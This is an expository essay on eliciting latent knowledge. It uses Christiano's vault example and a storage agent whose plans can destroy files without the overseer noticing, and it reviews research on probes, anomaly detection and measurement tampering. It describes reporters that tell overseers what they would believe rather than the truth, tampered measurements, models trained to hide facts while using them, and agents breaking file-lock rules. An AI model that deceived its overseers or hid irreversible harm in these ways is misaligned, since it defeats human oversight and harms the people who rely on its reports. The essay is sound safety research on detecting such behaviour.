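A reporter that has learned HumanAnswer also relies on a translation of a kind, which Christiano writes c*. It takes the agent's s′, works out what she would see, and returns whatever she would infer from that:

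c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

Suppose the agent's model contains one course of events in which the diamond stays put and another in which a thief takes it while the camera plays a recording. A correct c maps the first to "diamond there" and the second to "diamond gone". The evidence is identical in both, so c* maps both to "diamond there".

Christiano fears that training would find HumanAnswer because it may be simpler. Someone who has both world models can already specify HumanAnswer, but to specify IntendedAnswer they also need c, which could be long. It is fairer to compare c with what the overseer's model adds to the agent's model, since the two models describe the same world and share much of their content. People probably learn partly by looking for simple accounts that fit what they observe, so the human model may already be about as short as such a model can be, while nothing comparable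 keeps c short. Christiano doesn't consider this a firm argument, and he allows that c may be simple.

At the storage company, the answer could depend on the kind of loss. On an ordinary disk, c for "this file still exists" is a lookup in the disk's index. That is surely shorter than a description of how an IT manager draws conclusions from folder listings, so simplicity would favour the right reporter. If the agent has scattered an archive in encrypted fragments over several suppliers, the lookup becomes a long calculation while the description of the manager's reasoning gets no longer, so simplicity might no longer favour the right reporter.

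### Labels for "can this be undone?"

Suppose the storage agent's predictor forecasts the monthly bill, the folder listing and the error messages that staff will see. The company adds a reporter and trains it to answer the question "Could we get these files back?" The head of IT supplies the labels, but she can label only plans whose effects she recognizes.

| Plan | Direct translator | Human simulator | Her label |
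|---|---|---|---|
| Move old invoices to a cheaper disk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete a folder and its only backup | No | No | No |
| Return the contracts' blocks to the pool but keep their names in the folder | No | Yes | None, or a mistaken yes |
| Discard the key to an archive whose files still appear in the folder | No | Yes | None, or a mistaken yes |

Even 100,000 examples like those in the first two rows would not distinguish the reporters, which differ only in the last two rows. There, she either cannot give a label or gives one that rewards the simulator. Those are also the plans she needs a reporter for, since her written rule already covers the deletion in the second row.

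Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to limit the damage from mistaken labels. Training could count an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and a second model could point out how that person might have misjudged a case. Developers could also recheck any example with an unusually large influence on the reporter. These steps make the labels more accurate, but even perfectly accurate labels in the first two rows would still fit both reporters.

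The question about files also differs from the question about the diamond because it asks what would happen if somebody tried to recover them, while the diamond's presence in the room is a fact about the predicted course of events. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a clear failure of ELK only if the predictor's own task depends on the fact in question, so that some part of its computation tracks it. A predictor trained on bills and error messages may never compute the result of a recovery that nobody attempts, in which case there is no latent knowledge to elicit.

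The head of IT can avoid part of this problem by including the recovery in the plan. She asks the predictor what will happen if the agent releases the blocks on Monday, an engineer restores the backup on Friday, and a lawyer then opens the contracts. If the predicted evidence includes an error message on the lawyer's screen, even the human simulator will report the loss, because a person would see it. This check takes little effort and catches some of the cases in the table. If the recovery is predicted to work, she has reason to think the action can be undone, but a predicted failure rules out only the recovery she wrote down. A search over plans could also find one that passes the check for the wrong reason, such as a temporary copy on the lawyer's computer that will be gone a week later.

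### Trying the restoration on a copy

Training on better evidence than the overseer's judgement would penalize the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and supply the labels. She knows which trick she used, so her labels are right where the watchers would be wrong, and a reporter that imitates the watchers does badly. But a more thorough simulator would still do well in training. It checks for every software flaw that a person might think of exploiting, even if there are a hundred, and goes wrong only on tricks that no person could have devised.

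AI assistants might then teach people enough to devise more of those tricks, though people may still be unable to learn as fast as the predictor. As a last resort, people might adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may have no variable for "diamond", in which case its users could label only the camera pictures.

Labels for reversibility can also come from trials, which Christiano and colleagues don't discuss. The company can copy a disk, let the agent carry out its plan on the copy, and have engineers try to recover the data with every means they would have in reality. If they fail, the plan gets the label "no", even if nobody understood it or suspected a loss. The trial would supply correct labels for the last two rows of the table, and a reporter that relied on the folder listing would score worse. The company could pick plans at random, so it wouldn't need to know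 which ones were suspicious. The recovery tests on Git and SQLite described earlier checked the labels of known tools, whereas these trials would train a reporter to judge plans that nobody has tried.

The remedy is only partial, because training would now favour a reporter that predicts the results of trials, and its answers would be wrong wherever a trial gives the wrong result. A trial lasting an afternoon would not reveal that a disk clears itself every Sunday or that a supplier erases archives after 90 days. Trials also take engineers' time, so the sample may be too small to include rare kinds of loss.

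More seriously, the company can copy only what it controls. An agent could send the usage figures to a test mailbox and delete them a minute later, and the trial would show a perfect restoration. With a real mailbox at a rival supplier, people might have read the figures within that minute. A trial can show that data left the company, but somebody still has to judge whether that matters and whether the recipient would give the data back unread. Payments also require judgement, since a refund depends on the other party. The labels for these actions therefore come from human judgement again, and both reporters fit them.

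### Penalties meant to exclude the simulator

If the labels can't decide between the reporters, the training method might. Developers can choose the reporter with the lowest value of

error on labelled questions + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters make no errors on the labelled questions, so the penalty decides which of them wins. Christiano and colleagues tried several penalties and looked for a situation in which each would pick the simulator.

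A penalty on complexity can favor the simulator over the translator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. But that specification can get longer as the predictor grows, while the human model stays the same size. Suppose a predictor tracks every cell in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 square and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The translator must contain the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs the human rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is shorter once the objects are large enough.

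Penalizing computation is meant to favor the translator because it can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator must run inference in the human model for each question. But with a predictor of 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to look at so many of them to answer one question that imitating a person takes less computation. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one about complexity. Reusing the predictor's results might save the translator more computation as the predictor grows, and a training set with hard enough questions might make imitation take too much computation. They left the design of such a training set to further research.

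The third penalty would be based on all the computation that leads up to the variables the reporter reads. The translator can read an early variable, such as the diamond's position, but the simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. However, what a person will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is. In the counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that minimizes computation by answering as soon as either matter is settled will therefore say that the diamond is safe.

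This could happen at the storage company even without a robber. Suppose the agent plans to store the folder listing separately from the files, so that displaying it takes fewer resources, and then a month later, depending on prices, may release the blocks that hold the contracts. After the first step, the head of IT is certain to see the contracts' names, so a reporter of this kind could answer "nothing lost" before the predictor has reached the second step.

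Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing a reporter that works with many different predictors. This would penalize the simulator, which works with any predictor that makes videos, but not a translator, which produces gibberish with any predictor except its own. However, a simulator could get the best possible score by storing a short description of the intended predictor and outputting nonsense with any other.

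Comparing answers across many inputs is harder to defeat. Suppose the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber, and a harmless-looking pattern of memory use raises the chance of camera tampering from 1% to 49%. The predictor's model includes this connection, but people's models don't. When the pattern occurs, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The simulator has to explain this with human beliefs, under which tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time and hardly ever both together. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and these reports coincide about as often as chance predicts. Someone who compared many answers could notice that the simulator's reports coincide much less often than that.

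A reporter might learn to fake the expected pattern, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that it could do so with a model only slightly larger than the human one. They call this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

If they had to act without a solution, they would train a variety of reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust a plan when any reporter described tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails will probably give the answer a person would have given, so even a single alarm deserves attention. The storage company could make the agent ask whenever one reporter out of ten answers that the files can't be recovered. This works only if at least one of the ten catches each loss. Reporters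 trained on labels from the same head of IT may well miss the same losses, and each added reporter raises false alarms of its own.

### Consequences that come too late

Even a correct translation loses information. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI's model contains bacteria and the human model doesn't, so c can convey that Alice is sick but not which bacteria are in her lungs. In a more worrying example, a plan creates tiny machines that could easily overpower people. The human model has nothing that corresponds to the machines, so after translation people appear to be in control.

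Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem but later decided that it probably isn't. He argues that events people can't understand are harmful only if they have consequences people can understand. If the machines subtly bias people's brains so that they end up wanting to make paperclips, an AI that predicts this can report the bias without explaining the machines. People can also postpone the hard questions, because as long as they stay safe and can think freely, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then what to do.

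For the contracts, the first part of this argument works well if the agent looks far enough ahead. The head of IT doesn't need to understand blocks, because she understands "the contracts won't open". If the agent's predictions include the day when the lawyers look for the contracts, a correct c can report what happens that day, and F returns 1. But an agent that plans only as far as the next quarterly bill makes no prediction about a lawsuit in two years. Within that horizon, the only consequence she would recognize is a lower bill, and when the contracts fail to open, it is too late to ask.

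Christiano considers an AI that looks only a few weeks ahead when the harm takes decades to show. He argues that an AI that causes such harm, or could prevent it, must be doing some abstract reasoning about the long term, and that people could ask about that reasoning. This is persuasive when something is steering towards the harm, because steering requires foresight. But the storage agent loses the contracts only as a by-product of saving money, so its computation need not contain any reasoning about lawsuits that a reporter could translate. One could fairly call this poor prediction rather than poor translation, but a rule that makes an agent stop and ask is supposed to guard against both.

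The second part of the argument, about postponing hard questions, assumes that people can still act on what they learn later. Suppose a vault holds a lump of jade in 1763, a century before mineralogists found that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An AI with a modern model of minerals plans a process that will permanently turn the jadeite into nephrite. If the owners ask whether the jade will still be there, the most accurate answer in their vocabulary is yes. If their descendants come to value only jadeite, they will understand what happened but be unable to undo it.

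Christiano wants the AI to keep people's options open until they have learned more. This would protect the jadeite if the AI counted it as an option worth keeping. But the AI would need a standard for which changes close off options, and the owners can't base one on a distinction they have never drawn.

Christiano and colleagues describe a slower case, in which people live in an atmosphere slightly different from the one they are adapted to and their judgement deteriorates over time. An onlooker might never identify anything wrong, because the effects are so subtle and so far from ordinary experience. As a defence, they propose keeping people, where possible, in conditions like those they are adapted to. This doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular harm, which helps when the harm only becomes visible after the change is permanent.

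### Many dictionaries that fit the same answers

Wrong reporters other than the human simulator could also fit the labels. In mathematical logic, an interpretation assigns each word of a language to something in a chosen domain, and a set of sentences rarely has only one interpretation that makes them all true. The same is true here if we treat the labels as the sentences and the predictor's internal states as the domain. Training searches for an interpretation that makes the labels true, which may not be the one people intended. The word "diamond" could be assigned to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as all the labelled answers were correct.

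Many different reporters can fit the same labels. Suppose the storage agent's model had only five yes-or-no features, which gives 32 combinations. A reporter is any rule that assigns "recoverable" or "lost" to each combination. If the head of IT's labels covered 20 of the combinations, a reporter could assign either answer to each of the other 12. That leaves 2¹², or 4,096, reporters that agree with all her labels.

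Penalties on complexity would eliminate most of these, but a more systematic kind of wrong reporter might survive. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. A reporter could therefore work out which answer the overseer would give, then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. Its answers would all be true under its own interpretation, so a guarantee that reporters translate honestly would not exclude it. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either can object that they meant something else, but the predictor provides no such correction.

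The predictor's accuracy doesn't help the company choose among the 4,096 reporters either, because they all use the same predictor, and its forecasts of bills and folder listings are equally good whichever reporter the company attaches. *ELK Thought Dump* says the obvious standard of truth for a black-box learner is whether it predicts its observations correctly, and argues that this standard leaves no room for truth about people or objects in the outside world.

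Question-and-answer pairs can't rule out a bad dictionary without other evidence, such as the predictor's internal structure, though training may not find a bad one. Researchers could track a feature from when it first appears in training, or train the reporter on specialists' explanations of small parts of the network before asking it about the whole. If a feature called "file exists" had developed while the predictor was learning which files would open, that history would be evidence for one dictionary over its rivals that more labels of the same kind couldn't provide.

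### Checking the reason for a prediction

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 informal account of the Alignment Research Center's research at the time, Christiano described an approach that doesn't require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. Researchers first collect cases without tampering, in which the predicted pictures keep showing a diamond. They then look inside the predictor for the normal explanation of why the diamond keeps appearing, which they call π. This explanation should correspond to the diamond staying where it is and the camera working, but nobody has to put it into words. If the predicted picture for a new plan shows a diamond and π doesn't explain why, they treat the plan as suspect.

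This check suits the plan with the blocks. Normally the folder listing shows the contracts because the files are there. Under the agent's plan, it shows them because the names remain after the contents are gone, so the usual explanation no longer holds and the agent has to ask. The check never uses the overseer's concept of a file, so it doesn't need c.

It also doesn't show whether an action can be undone, which is what the head of IT asked. When the agent deletes the only copy of a folder in the ordinary way, the folder disappears from the listing for the ordinary reason and nothing looks anomalous, so she would still need her written rule for such deletions. The first move to any new archive might count as an anomaly even if it were easy to reverse. The normal cases must also contain no unnoticed losses, or the explanation that researchers extract from them will cover such losses too.

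Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors of this general kind on language models that researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours. They tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules to pick out cases that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods may be useful where little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

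## Experiments on finding human concepts inside trained models

Most of the methods considered so far assume that the agent's network contains something corresponding to "this file still exists", and that the overseer can find it even in cases she can't check. Researchers can test both assumptions with experiments on a network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes an input.

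### Do separately trained models resemble one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks with different designs and training data are converging on similar concepts. Huh and colleagues found that as image models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items more and more alike. For example, an image model might place photographs of cats close to photographs of dogs and far from photographs of bridges, and a language model might arrange the captions in the same way. They suggested that the models are approaching one shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. If networks do converge, one explanation would be that the world itself favours certain concepts. In that case, human concepts would probably be among them, since people learn from the same world.

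A common way to measure the resemblance is to list each item's nearest neighbours, say ten, in each model and count how many appear on both lists. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including the distances between distant items.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that large networks can score highly on such measures by accident. They have longer lists of numbers and more layers, which create more chances for a spurious match, especially when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. The paper corrects for this by shuffling the items, so that a photograph is no longer paired with its own caption, and discounting whatever similarity remains. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the trend with size for measures of the whole arrangement, but not for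 measures of nearest neighbours. Larger models still matched better on which items are closest to each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

The correction may have removed a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can make the trend disappear, so they leave open whether whole arrangements converge. They also found that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement appear reliably between independently trained models. This is a reason to be cautious about the storage agent, which learned from bills and disk traffic.

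Researchers also disagree about what the resemblance means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical criticism, argues that some of the apparent resemblance may come from spurious correlations, and that researchers should also study what a representation does when a system performs a task.

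Even real agreement about neighbours might not help with a rule for flagging irreversible actions. An archive whose key still exists and an archive whose key is gone have the same size, owner and file names. The head of IT and the agent might both treat them as close neighbours, but her rule has to separate them. Most of the evidence also comes from images and text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the results of actions. This gap matters here because "this cannot be undone" is a claim about actions.

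### Concepts that people lacked or divide differently

Chess provides evidence that people can learn some concepts that a model has and they lack. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from its network that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters were shown positions that illustrated each concept and became better at solving such positions.

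So a trained network can hold useful concepts that experts lack, and experts can learn at least some of them. The study involved only four people, and better play doesn't prove they acquired the same concept as the network. Chess also makes teaching easier because there are strong programs to check an answer against. If the head of IT needed similar lessons to judge a plan, she would have to take them before the agent acted.

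Sparse autoencoders are a more general way to look for a network's concepts. A single number in an activation list seldom has a clear meaning, because many concepts share the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original list from them. Researchers then look at the texts for which each feature is large and name the feature accordingly. They don't specify the concepts in advance, so the features give a rough idea of whether human categories appear without anyone looking for them in particular.

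Learned features often match human concepts imperfectly. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so a "deletion" feature might become separate features for deleting a database row, a photograph and a branch of code. In feature absorption, a narrower feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A "deletion" feature might respond to most deletions but not to "truncate", a command that empties a table, because that command has its own feature. An overseer who tied her rule to the general feature would then miss every truncation.

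These patterns depend partly on the autoencoder, so they don't prove that the underlying model divides the concept in the same way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one dominant direction in a model's activations can cause much of the disagreement between separately trained autoencoders. In the affected models, the autoencoders shared only 4% to 39.5% of their 50 top-ranked features. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the shared proportion to between 73% and 99.5%. The low initial overlap was therefore mostly due to a fault in the tool, and was not good evidence of alien or unstable concepts.

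### How a linear probe works

An overseer who already knows which concept she wants can look for it directly with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. For "the company can still recover its files", she would proceed as follows:

1. She collects plans and labels each one 1 if the files are recoverable afterwards and 0 if they are not.
2. She runs the model on each plan and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, z. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect mistaken tool calls, takes z from the last token of the call. A token is a word or a piece of one.
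3. She leaves the model unchanged and fits a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the formula below gives probabilities close to her labels.
4. She tests the probe on plans that she left out of the fitting.

p(recoverable) = σ(w · z + b)

The product w · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but if z were just (1.5, 0.5), with weights (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the probe would give about an 88% chance that the files are recoverable.

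Researchers usually report a probe's quality as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

A probe is a weighted sum with a threshold, so it amounts to a guess at one piece of c in the linear form that Lang and Forré assume. A guess that succeeds on held-out plans of the same kind may still be wrong, because a human simulator, which predicts what the overseer would believe, could also succeed on them. Only a test set that includes cases where a simulator and a direct translator disagree can distinguish the two. Training a model against a probe's score may also make the probe unreliable.

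### Probes without labels, and models with two sets of answers

In 2022 Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that hardly needs labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they affirm or deny a statement. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to the affirmed version and p⁻ the probability it gives to the denied one, training minimizes

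(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second rules out the easy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. The result doesn't show which end of the scale means "true", so researchers use a few labelled examples to determine this.

CCS avoids copying errors from human labels, but its training objective can't rule out a human simulator. People who believe a statement usually disbelieve its denial, so a probe for what a person would believe can satisfy the objective as well as a probe for the truth. Fabien Roger also found in 2023 that choosing the direction was enough to give some probes with random weights a high AUROC.

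Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test in which a model's output sometimes differs from the truth. They wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob counts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight models separately on each set, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

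In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's own answers averaged an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, which served as the floor, and a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The table shows how much of the gap between them each method recovered.

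| Method | Questions used to fit the probe | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on affirmed and denied pairs | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference between the average "true" and "false" activations | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 69% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions, labels only for the direction | 54% |
| CCS | All questions, labels only for the direction | 15% |

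When training included all of Alice's questions, the best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts. So a probe could often find the right answer in the models' activations even when their output was wrong. CCS did worst when it used all the data, which was how its designers meant it to be used.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a review was positive but only 40% on science questions. When the researchers varied the wording of the prompt for one model, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero. The choice of layer could also determine the result, because probes on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best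 one on the labelled questions. An overseer could apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

A probe that predicted these models' answers would have failed on Bob's questions, so the experiment rules out that kind of simulator. But the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions, and a probe that predicted what a well-informed person would say would have scored perfectly. The models had also been trained to answer correctly in Alice's prompts, which probably made the truth easier to find, whereas the storage agent has never had to report whether a file is recoverable.

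### A test that the human simulator fails

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closer to the overseer's situation by turning the SmartVault thought experiment into short computer programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then make changes, and three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description includes the word "Diamond". A robber can take the diamond and leave a hard rock in its place, while other code makes the remaining measurements show nothing wrong.

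The researchers labelled 5,000 programs by their measurements, all from a trusted set built so that the measurements were always right. Another 20,000 programs were untrusted, and in 10% of these the measurements indicated a diamond that was no longer there. The methods under test could use the measurements from both sets, but not information about whether the diamond was really there in the untrusted programs. The researchers scored each method on how well it distinguished programs where the diamond was present from those where it was missing, among programs whose measurements were all positive.

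A human simulator that relies on the measurements can't do better than chance on this test, because the measurements are the same for a real diamond and a fake one. The benchmark is therefore more informative than a test on ordinary held-out examples.

One method for detecting tampering trains a probe to separate programs whose measurements disagree from programs whose measurements agree, on the theory that failed and successful attempts to tamper with the measurements look similar inside the model. The storage company might have similar evidence if a folder listing showed a file but a check of its contents failed. A probe trained on such partial failures might also respond when the agent removed the contents and every check still passed.

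Another method removes the direction in the activations that best indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. This is meant to remove the information a human simulator would use and test whether what remains indicates the diamond's presence.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. On a second dataset, stories in which an AI either earns a profit or deceives its auditors, the methods based on probes helped but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. A probe fitted in the obvious way on the trusted stories did worse than chance, tending to rank the fake successes above the real ones. On a set of programs judged by test cases, no method significantly improved on the baselines.

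These results show that a network trained only to predict measurements sometimes represents whether the measurements are false, and that a probe can sometimes find that representation without labels for the difficult cases. They also show why good results on trusted examples are weak evidence. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the datasets by hand, and they consider the diamond programs their least realistic dataset.

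### Probes for high-stakes situations

Later work has made probes easier to use on ordinary text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have substantial real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o, a language model, write the training examples and label them as high-stakes or low-stakes. They tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool use and conversations about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these too, and people confirmed a sample of its labels.

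The probes ran on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model that was already processing the conversation, so they needed about a million times less computation than a separate model that read the text. They ranked examples about as well as medium-sized language models. But when only 1% of low-stakes cases could be flagged by mistake, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

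If one action in 100 were high-stakes and these rates still held, then out of 10,000 actions the probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flag 99 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose using the probes as a first filter that takes little computation and passes uncertain cases to a larger model. This combination did better than either alone for the same amount of computation. As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run also improved its performance considerably.

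A human simulator would do very well on this test, because the labels record what a reader of the text would conclude and the researchers removed examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain a widely shared human category and that a probe for it works on unfamiliar kinds of text. It doesn't show that the probe would respond to a danger the reader had missed, such as an innocent-looking command that returns the contracts' blocks to the pool.

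### Models that describe another model's activations

Researchers train a probe to answer one question, chosen in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations. The user writes a question with placeholders, and a program adds the other model's activations at those positions. During training, the oracle learns to classify statements, to predict the text just before or after the recorded activations, and to answer questions about the instructions the other model received. Researchers know the right answers for all three tasks because they have the original text.

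The storage company could ask such an oracle whether the agent's plan leaves any readable copy of the contracts. However, the oracle might reconstruct the text the agent had read and then answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this "text inversion" and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. An oracle that did this would be a slightly different form of human simulator.

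Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles invent details and give vague answers. When the researchers changed the training data, supplied activations from more layers and altered how the program inserts them, the oracles became more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states in its answer may not reflect the signs of uncertainty in its own activations. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree reduces invented details, but not errors that every sample shares.

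Some experiments avoid part of the problem by training a secret into the model. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a word without ever writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but the researchers could recover it from both the model's behaviour and its activations.

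In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying it when asked. Models in one family wrote replies suited to a female user but denied having any information about the user's gender. The researchers scored each technique for uncovering the fact by whether it helped a second model guess it. In all three settings, the most effective techniques didn't use activations. Instead, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue.

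The result is encouraging for an overseer who has no access to an agent's activations, because asking differently can reveal a fact that a direct question doesn't. But the secrets affected the models' replies, so someone studying those replies might have guessed some of the secrets. A loss that leaves no trace in the agent's replies or in the folder listing would be a harder test.

### Concepts a model can put into words

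In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines the part of a model's activations that it can report in words. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, doesn't need labelled examples. For each layer, it measures how small changes in the activations affect the final layer at the same position and later ones, and averages the effects over 1,000 prompts in a table J. For an activation list h, the lens then gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

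lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that these activations generally make the model more likely to produce, even if it doesn't produce them this time.

The researchers checked that the lens picks out activations that affect what the model reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about to name "Soccer" as its chosen sport, they replaced the direction for that word with the one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express, which made up only 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for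 swapping the remainder.

Most of a concept's representation therefore lies outside the part that controls what the model reports. One experiment shows why this matters for a flag. Researchers asked the model to continue a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. It supplied one, but the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens's readings. The word did appear when they asked what part of speech came next. The model used the property both times, but the property's name became available only when the model had to give it.

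Similarly, the lens could fail to show "permanent" or "lost" even if the storage agent's plan depends on no other copy of the contracts existing. Asking whether the files are recoverable might make those words appear. The basic lens also covers only single tokens, and a condition such as "no copy survives with either supplier" may not have a single word. The researchers do describe extensions to longer phrases.

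Some readings go beyond the visible text. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens produced words such as "secretly" and "trick". But the main tests of reporting compare the readings with the model's output, not with independent facts about the world. A model that tends to repeat what its overseer would believe could pass these tests, and the lens might then show what the overseer would believe.

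### Whether the reading keeps up with events

Even a concept as simple as "locked" can become hard to read inside a model after the facts change. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave language-model agents a small file system and told them never to move or delete a locked file. The agents saw the state of every lock at the start. Later, they received messages that a lock had switched, but the messages left out its new state. The agents could always work out the current state from the history, as the researchers did to label the examples.

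Linear probes on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, separated locked files from unlocked ones well, scoring 0.83 to 0.97, when nothing had changed since the last stated value. They scored only 0.47 to 0.69 when the stated value was out of date. When the researchers asked the model directly, without letting it reason first, its AUROC was 0.99 if the stated value was current and 0.28 if it was out of date, so in the second case it tended to give the old state.

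Across all cases, the probes were right about 79% of the time, after adjusting for how common each answer was. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt reached 77% without using any activations. A simulator of someone who remembered only the opening list would also do well on the files that hadn't changed. A probe can therefore score well overall and still fail on the cases that matter most to an overseer, where an event has made an earlier description false.

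Having the right state also didn't ensure that an agent acted on it. When an accurate table of the locks appeared directly before the command, 32% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete files still broke the rule. The figure was 6% when the model wrote out its own reasoning at that point. An overseer who could read "locked" from the activations could still use it to stop the command, but couldn't conclude that the agent's plan had taken the lock into account.

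### No probe for reversibility yet

Nobody appears to have published a probe or identified an internal feature for whether an action can be undone. The closest work, *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), reads an agent's activations just before it acts and predicts whether its next tool call will be low, medium or high risk. Looking up information is generally low risk, creating or writing something within limits is medium, and authentication, outside communication and dangerous commands are high.

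Tatsat and Shater assigned these labels using groups of keywords. They trained the probes on recorded tool use and also tested them, without retraining, on a separate benchmark. The probes predicted whether the agent needed a tool more reliably than they predicted the tool's risk, and the risk predictions were more sensitive to the move to the benchmark. Tatsat and Shater built the probes on features from sparse autoencoders so that people could inspect the reasons for a warning, though they acknowledge that probes on the raw activations predict better.

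The keywords don't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. A login may count as high risk even though the user can log out again, while an ordinary write may destroy the only copy of a contract. A simulator of a person who judged tools by their names would do well on these labels. The probe can warn before the agent has written the call, but like a table of tools, it misses unexpected effects of familiar actions.

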